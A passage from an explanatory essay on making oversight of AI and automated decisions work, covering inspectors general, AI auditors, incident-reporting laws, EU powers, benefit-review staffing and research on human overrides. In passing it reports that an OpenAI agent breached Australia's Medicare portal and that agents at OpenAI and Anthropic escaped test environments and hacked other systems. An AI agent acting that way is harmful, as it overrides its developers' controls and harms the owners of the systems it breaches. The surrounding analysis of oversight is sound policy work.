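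An inspector general can't force an agency to fix anything. But the agency has to respond to recommendations, and Congress, which controls its budget, receives regular reports on the ones the agency hasn't carried out.

Even a right to "all" records has been disputed. In 2010 the FBI began withholding some files from the Justice Department's inspector general, including grand jury evidence and wiretap material, on the grounds that other laws restricted who could see them. In July 2015 the department's lawyers largely agreed, concluding that the inspector general could have such material for many investigations but not all. Michael Horowitz, the inspector general at the time, objected that he would need permission from the department he was supposed to investigate.

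Congress responded with the Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016, which gives inspectors general a right to their agency's records despite any other law, unless Congress expressly limits their access by name. A good test of any overseer's right to information is whether it prevails over a conflicting law, contract or claim of secrecy, and who decides.

Inspectors general can still be dismissed. In January 2025 President Trump removed about 17 of them by email, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. That September, a federal judge ruled the removals unlawful but didn't reinstate the inspectors, partly because the president could give proper notice and dismiss them again. Their successors still have a legal right to records, but may be slower to use it after seeing these dismissals. A checker should therefore find out who can remove the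 overseer, and how quickly.

### Auditors for AI developers

Companies that build the most capable AI models will soon get more outside scrutiny, much of it from auditors. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. The outside auditors promised under the White House Accord are due sooner, by 31 December 2026, as are the internal safety teams discussed earlier.

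Under the Accord, each company hires its own auditor, so an auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to go easy on the company. A regulator could weaken this incentive by approving a list of auditors, or by requiring contracts to last several years so that a company can't replace an auditor who finds too many problems.

The contract is the first thing to read, because it should show whether the auditor can:

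- choose which logs and incidents to examine, instead of receiving a selection;
- interview employees without a manager or company lawyer present;
- run tests on the model itself, including versions that the company uses only internally;
- say publicly that the company refused a request.

An auditor whose contract lacks the first of these is in the same position as the auditor for whom the head of the benefits office picked the 30 claims. The last would have helped the Ombudsman, whose report didn't make clear how much his office couldn't establish. Even with all of them, an audit changes nothing if the auditor tells only the company's executives that a model is unsafe and they release it anyway. The auditor should report at the same time to the board and to an authority that can act.

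### Incident reports and the Medicare breach

Annual audits will often come too late, so some laws also require companies to report serious incidents soon after they happen. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California has since January 2026 required large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York will require them to report within 72 hours starting in January 2027. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

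An Australian case shows why the deadline matters. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government didn't hear about it until September, as Information Age reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

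Even if the breach happened on the last day of June and the government learned of it on the first of September, the government went 63 days without knowing. During that time its engineers had no particular reason to fix the vulnerability, look for other intruders or work out whose records were exposed. If a portal keeps its access logs for 60 days, the best evidence of what an intruder did may be gone before anyone looks for it. The government also had to take the company's word for what happened in the meantime. Fortunately, the harm turned out to be small, but nobody in the government could have known that in July.

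Neither American law would necessarily have fixed this. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers events that cause death or injury, along with some in which a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A data breach with minor effects might not qualify. The reports also go to state officials, not to the people running a portal in Australia. A better rule would require the developer to tell the affected system's owner within a few days, even if the cause is still unclear.

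A company that must report an incident within 72 hours will sometimes report things that turn out to be nothing, and officials who get too many false alarms may stop reading the reports carefully. A brief first notice followed by a fuller report a few weeks later would reduce this problem. The deadline is also usually counted from when the company discovers the incident, so it does little about a company that is slow to look. The checker should ask for the dates when each incident happened, when the company found out, and when it told someone outside.

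### The European Commission

The European Commission has the strongest powers of any of these overseers. The EU's AI Act, which sets rules on human reviewers, also regulates the general-purpose models that underlie chatbots and agents. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

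The Act lets the Commission demand documents and fine a company that supplies incorrect or misleading ones. If the documents aren't enough, the Commission can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Australia's Ombudsman needed this kind of verification in 2017, when the only people vouching for the scheme's legality worked for the departments running it.

However, the powers may not cover testing done before a model is released. By mid-October 2026 the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after agents at both companies escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) notes that some lawyers think a research exemption puts such testing outside the Act. If they are right, the Commission could inspect a model once it is on sale but not while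 the company is still experimenting with it, which is when several of the worst incidents have happened. Lawmakers could settle this the same way as the similar inspectors general's dispute of 2015, by stating which rule prevails.

Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission plans to open formal investigations into both companies as early as December. Those investigations should show whether the Commission is willing to use its powers under the Act against companies that resist.

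### Why developers limit access

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit outsiders' access, the most serious of which is security. A model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are valuable to thieves and foreign governments, and each additional person with access increases the risk of theft. A detailed list of a model's weaknesses would also help anyone who wanted to misuse the model.

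An auditor seldom needs a copy of the model's weights. She can test the model on site, on the company's computers, and leave without taking any files. Inspectors general already read classified documents under similar restrictions. If she finds a weakness that criminals could exploit, she can withhold the details until the company has fixed it, provided the delay has an end date.

Companies are also right to worry about trade secrets, since an auditor may work for a competitor next year. A confidentiality agreement can cover how the company trains its models while leaving the auditor free to publish whether the company passed. If the company alone decides what counts as a secret, it will be tempted to include whatever embarrasses it. A regulator or an arbitrator should settle disputes, and the auditor should be able to publish how many requests the company refused on these grounds.

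Cost is the weakest of the three objections for the largest companies. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $5 million audit would cost them less than 1% of it. People who understand these models well enough to find what a company has missed are probably scarcer than money, and many of them already work for the companies. An audit by people without that knowledge could do harm, because the company could cite it as proof that someone had checked.

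## What to do when an oversight role fails the check

An organisation whose overseer can't do the job has five choices, and it should usually consider them in this order:

1. Supply the missing information, power or time.
2. Narrow the role to what a person can do.
3. Move responsibility to whoever has the power.
4. Treat the decision as automated, tell people so, and give them a quick way to appeal.
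5. Stop using the system.

The list starts with changes that produce a useful overseer and ends with giving up on having one. It isn't ordered by urgency, so if the system is hurting people now, the organisation should pause it before choosing a repair.

HMRC, the British tax authority, eventually did this with a scheme to find people who claimed child benefit after moving abroad. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reports that a 2024 pilot compared Home Office travel records with payroll tax data, which can show that someone still works in Britain. The full scheme dropped that comparison from its early stages. At first HMRC also suspended payments without warning, according to the Public Accounts Committee. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that about 23,800 families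 lost payments, around 13,700 of them wrongly. One of the families wrongly affected had missed its flight because a child had a seizure at the departure gate.

The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) records that HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls from claimants, who were in effect doing the checks the scheme had left out. HMRC stopped opening new enquiries in October 2025 and restarted in March 2026 with changes and tighter control. About 9,600 of the families were ineligible, so abandoning the scheme would also have had a cost.

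Moving responsibility is the option organisations most easily overlook. In the example office, only the head can make the software supplier fix a fault. The head could therefore sign a monthly statement of how many people wrongly lost payments, and the office could remove the duty to ensure every decision is correct from the reviewers' job description. This would give the head a reason to get faults fixed, though it wouldn't directly protect claimants.

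### Comparing repairs for the example office

The office's three-minute checks now catch 12 of the day's 30 errors. A comparison of the repairs needs some assumptions:

- The office texts every flagged claimant the reason for the flag, waits a week before stopping the payment, and adds any reply to the file. This could expose the six daily errors that only the claimant knows about.
- A full reading takes nine minutes and catches 80% of all errors. (In the seeded tests, a reviewer with nine minutes caught 83% of the errors that left a sign, and some claimants won't reply.)
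- The software's confidence scores can pick out 200 flags that contain 24 of the 30 errors.
- Of the other 400 claimants, 40 reply, including four of the six whose flags are wrong.
- Reviewers wrongly reject 1% of the correct flags they read, and the office has scrapped its ten-minute override form.

| Arrangement | Reviewers | Errors caught | Wrongful stops left | Correct flags rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
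| Today's three-minute checks, without texts | 5 | 12 | 18 | 6 |
| Three-minute checks, with claimants' replies | 5 | Up to 15 | At least 15 | 6 |
| Full reading of all 600 flags | 15 | 24 | 6 | 6 |
| Full reading of the 200 riskiest flags | 5 | 19 | 11 | 2 |
| The same, plus the 40 other files with replies | 6 | 22 | 8 | 2 |
| No reviewers | 0 | 0 | 30, before appeals | 0 |

Fifteen reviewers protect the most claimants, but they prevent only five more wrongful stops a day than five reviewers who read the riskiest flags. Adding a sixth reviewer to those five to read the replies prevents three more a day.

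The cheaper plans depend on how well the software sorts its own flags. If the 200 "riskiest" flags contained only 10 errors, as a random 200 would, the five reviewers would catch eight, fewer than they catch now. The change is an improvement only if the 200 contain more than 15 errors. To check the sorting, the reviewers could also read ten of the other 400 files at random each day. After six weeks they would have read 300, which should contain four or five errors if the sorting works and about 15 if it doesn't. The random files would also keep reviewers in practice on ordinary claims, which matters if the World Economic Forum piece is right that people lose skills when AI does the work.

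With six reviewers, no one would read the cases of 360 claimants a day, and two of those claimants would wrongly lose their money. The office would have to tell all 360 that software made the decision and, in the EU, find a legal basis for it. The EDPS would go further and have organisations presume that a decision is automated whenever staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations.

The office could instead keep paying everyone whose flag nobody has read. If the five reviewers read only the riskiest 200, this would protect the six people with wrong flags among the other 400, but the office would also keep paying 394 people who aren't entitled to the money. That makes sense only if a wrongful stop is at least about 66 times as bad as a wrongful payment. A better compromise is to keep paying anyone who objects until a reviewer has read the file.

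Allowing appeals after the payment stops would help much less than texting the claimant beforehand. Cigna expected about 5% of its patients to appeal, and at that rate, six wrongful stops a day would lead to about one appeal every three days. Replying to a text is easier than writing an appeal, and the claimant can do it while she still has money for the rent.

If the office keeps to the limit of six wrongful stops a day suggested earlier, only the plan with fifteen reviewers meets it. An office that can't afford them should improve the software, admit publicly that it accepts more errors, or stop using the software.

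The organization could also stop using only part of the system. Suppose 20 of the daily flags depend on matching names, and ten of those are wrong. Switching off the name-matching flags would prevent up to ten wrongful stops but let through ten wrongful payments, a tradeoff most people would probably accept.

Some systems are not worth repairing. The EDPS argues, for example, that employers should reject software that claims to recognise job applicants' emotions, rather than rely on a person to limit the harm.

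### Whether more power makes decisions worse

Giving reviewers more power helps only if they use it well, and there is good evidence that many people don't. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail judges in a large American city. An algorithm recommends whether to release each defendant before trial, and the judges often overrule it. By law, they should consider only the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime.

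Angelova and colleagues compared the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released with what the rate would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of people. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the researchers estimated it from similar defendants who came before other judges. This was reasonable because the court assigned cases almost at random.

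On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

These judges clearly had authority, and they had information about defendants that the algorithm lacked. Many seem to have used this information badly. The weaker judges became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had committed a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, they also put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money.

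The better judges had similar politics to the others and about as much experience, though fewer had worked in law enforcement. An office therefore probably can't identify its best reviewers from their CVs, so it has to measure whose overrides are right. If one reviewer rejects flags at random, as in the earlier comparison, the office can train him or have a colleague confirm his overrides without limiting anyone else's power to override.

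*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found across 106 experiments that, on average, people working with an AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small.

The average combines two opposite results. When people alone did better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI did better, adding a person made its results worse by 0.54. In one set of experiments, people identified fake hotel reviews correctly 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. With photographs of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment.

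This is a reason to test reviewers without the software before giving them more power over it. It also casts doubt on two popular fixes, explanations and confidence scores, because neither made a significant difference on average. Having the person and the AI do separate parts of the task looked more promising, but only three experiments had tried it and the gain could be due to chance.

All the experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so the AI systems in them were much weaker than today's. Better AI might make the results worse, since it more often outperforms the human. The meta-analysis also can't show how well experienced staff do in their own jobs.

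The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 realistic but invented cases. Groups that combined several people and several AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI, because people and AI made different mistakes. This supports having reviewers judge some claims independently and then comparing their answers with the software's, but it doesn't show that one person can correct an AI whose answer she has already seen.

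Defenders of human oversight can also reply that accuracy is only one of its purposes. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) identifies two others: making somebody accountable, and bringing empathy and context into a decision. In its hypothetical example, a teacher talks to a failing student and learns that he has been looking after his siblings. She can then extend his deadlines instead of just recording a low mark.

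I think this reply is right, but it doesn't justify a role that has failed the check. A reviewer with three minutes and no telephone can't learn about a claimant's siblings. Holding her accountable for errors she couldn't prevent only makes her a moral crumple zone. An office that wants empathy or accountability from its reviewers has to give them the means, and it should then also measure whether claimants get a hearing.

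### Proving that oversight works before relying on it

An organisation usually discovers that its oversight is weak only after the system has harmed people. Green (2021) argues that requiring human oversight can even help government agencies and their suppliers escape accountability. He proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using any algorithm for that decision and show empirical evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

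The example office could run a trial in which the software flags 60 claims a day and reviewers decide each one, but no payments stop. After four weeks, the office would have about 60 errors to judge the reviewers by. Someone would still have to establish the right answer to all 1,200 claims, which would take 180 hours at nine minutes each.

Langer and colleagues warn that such results may not transfer to other settings, and that uncertainty about what counts as compliance is hardest on small businesses. Governments could partly address this objection by paying for shared tests of common systems. A large agency that stops people's income has a much weaker objection, because 180 hours is six days' work for its five reviewers.

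Officials judged HMRC's pilot a success, then launched a scheme without one of the pilot's most important checks. Evidence about oversight should therefore apply to the version people will use, and removing a safeguard should require a new trial.

Johann Laux, a legal scholar, takes a complementary approach that he calls "institutionalised distrust". Democracies don't assume that officials are wise and honest, so they have elections and courts, and people can trust them more as a result. Laux would design oversight on the same assumption about overseers. The EDPS lists his six principles:

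- Organisations justify their use of the system in detailed reports.
- Overseers such as auditors serve limited terms or rotate.
- Several people take part in important decisions.
- Each overseeing body has a narrow mandate.
- People can challenge decisions in court.
- The organisation publishes how its oversight works and how well it performs in tests.

The principles can conflict. An auditor who rotates out after two years has less time to grow friendly with the company, but also less time to understand its systems. Groups can amplify their members' mistakes as well as correct them. The EDPS adds that the approach may fail where an organisation's norms are biased, because everyone who checks a decision may share those norms. Publishing test results seems the most valuable of the six principles, because it lets outsiders see whether the other five are working.

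Delay is a more serious objection. Palmer, in *The red flag for AI?*, compares human review of every decision to the old British rule that kept cars to walking pace. He prefers testing before launch, live monitoring, automatic shutdowns and fast ways to contest a decision. This is sensible where an organisation can correct mistakes quickly, but less convincing for a family that can't pay the rent this week. Delay does less harm to the claimant if the office keeps paying until someone reads the file, though the public then bears the cost.

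### Who should answer for the errors

The same measurements can show who is responsible when reviewers miss errors. Suppose all five reviewers resemble the one in the seeded tests, who caught half of the visible errors in the ordinary queue but five-sixths when given more time and no targets.

The office now misses 18 errors a day. Six leave no sign on the screen, and reviewers would catch another eight under those better conditions. The people who designed the process and set the workload should answer for those 14. The remaining four could be due to the reviewers' skill, training or carelessness.

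For a particular error, the office can look for evidence like this:

| Finding | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| The sign was in the office's records but not on her screen | The designer, or the manager who refused to connect the records |
| She rejected the flag and the payment stopped anyway | Whoever reversed her decision or left the fault in the payments system |
| She had three minutes for a nine-minute task | The manager who set the workload |
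| All five reviewers miss the same kind of error | Whoever is responsible for the screen, the training or the rules |
| She had the file, the time and the authority, and never opened it | The reviewer |

Blame also depends on what each person knew. A reviewer's email warning that three minutes was too short counts heavily against a manager who ignored it. A manager who never timed the work can't plead ignorance, since finding out would have been easy. If the supplier knew that name-matching flags were unreliable and kept quiet, much of the blame moves to the supplier, but it stays with the office if the supplier disclosed the problem and the office didn't tell its reviewers. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* criticises the EU law for concentrating on providers when people's work setting also causes them to over-rely on AI.

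The EDPS recommends replacing the question "Why didn't the controller stop it?" with questions about why so many alerts piled up and why the procedures didn't help. These questions are a good place to start an investigation, but they shouldn't automatically clear the person at the controls. The operator and the company can both be at fault, as in the Tempe crash.

Blaming people more harshly may not improve their decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. Recommendations may also protect the people who follow them from blame. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) found that a recommendation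 of leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, perhaps because a judge who follows the algorithm has less to fear if the defendant reoffends.

If a manager investigated only the overrides that went wrong, a benefits reviewer would learn that confirming the system's decisions is safer than overriding them. The office should investigate wrongful confirmations just as thoroughly, starting with what was on the reviewer's screen and how long she had to read it.
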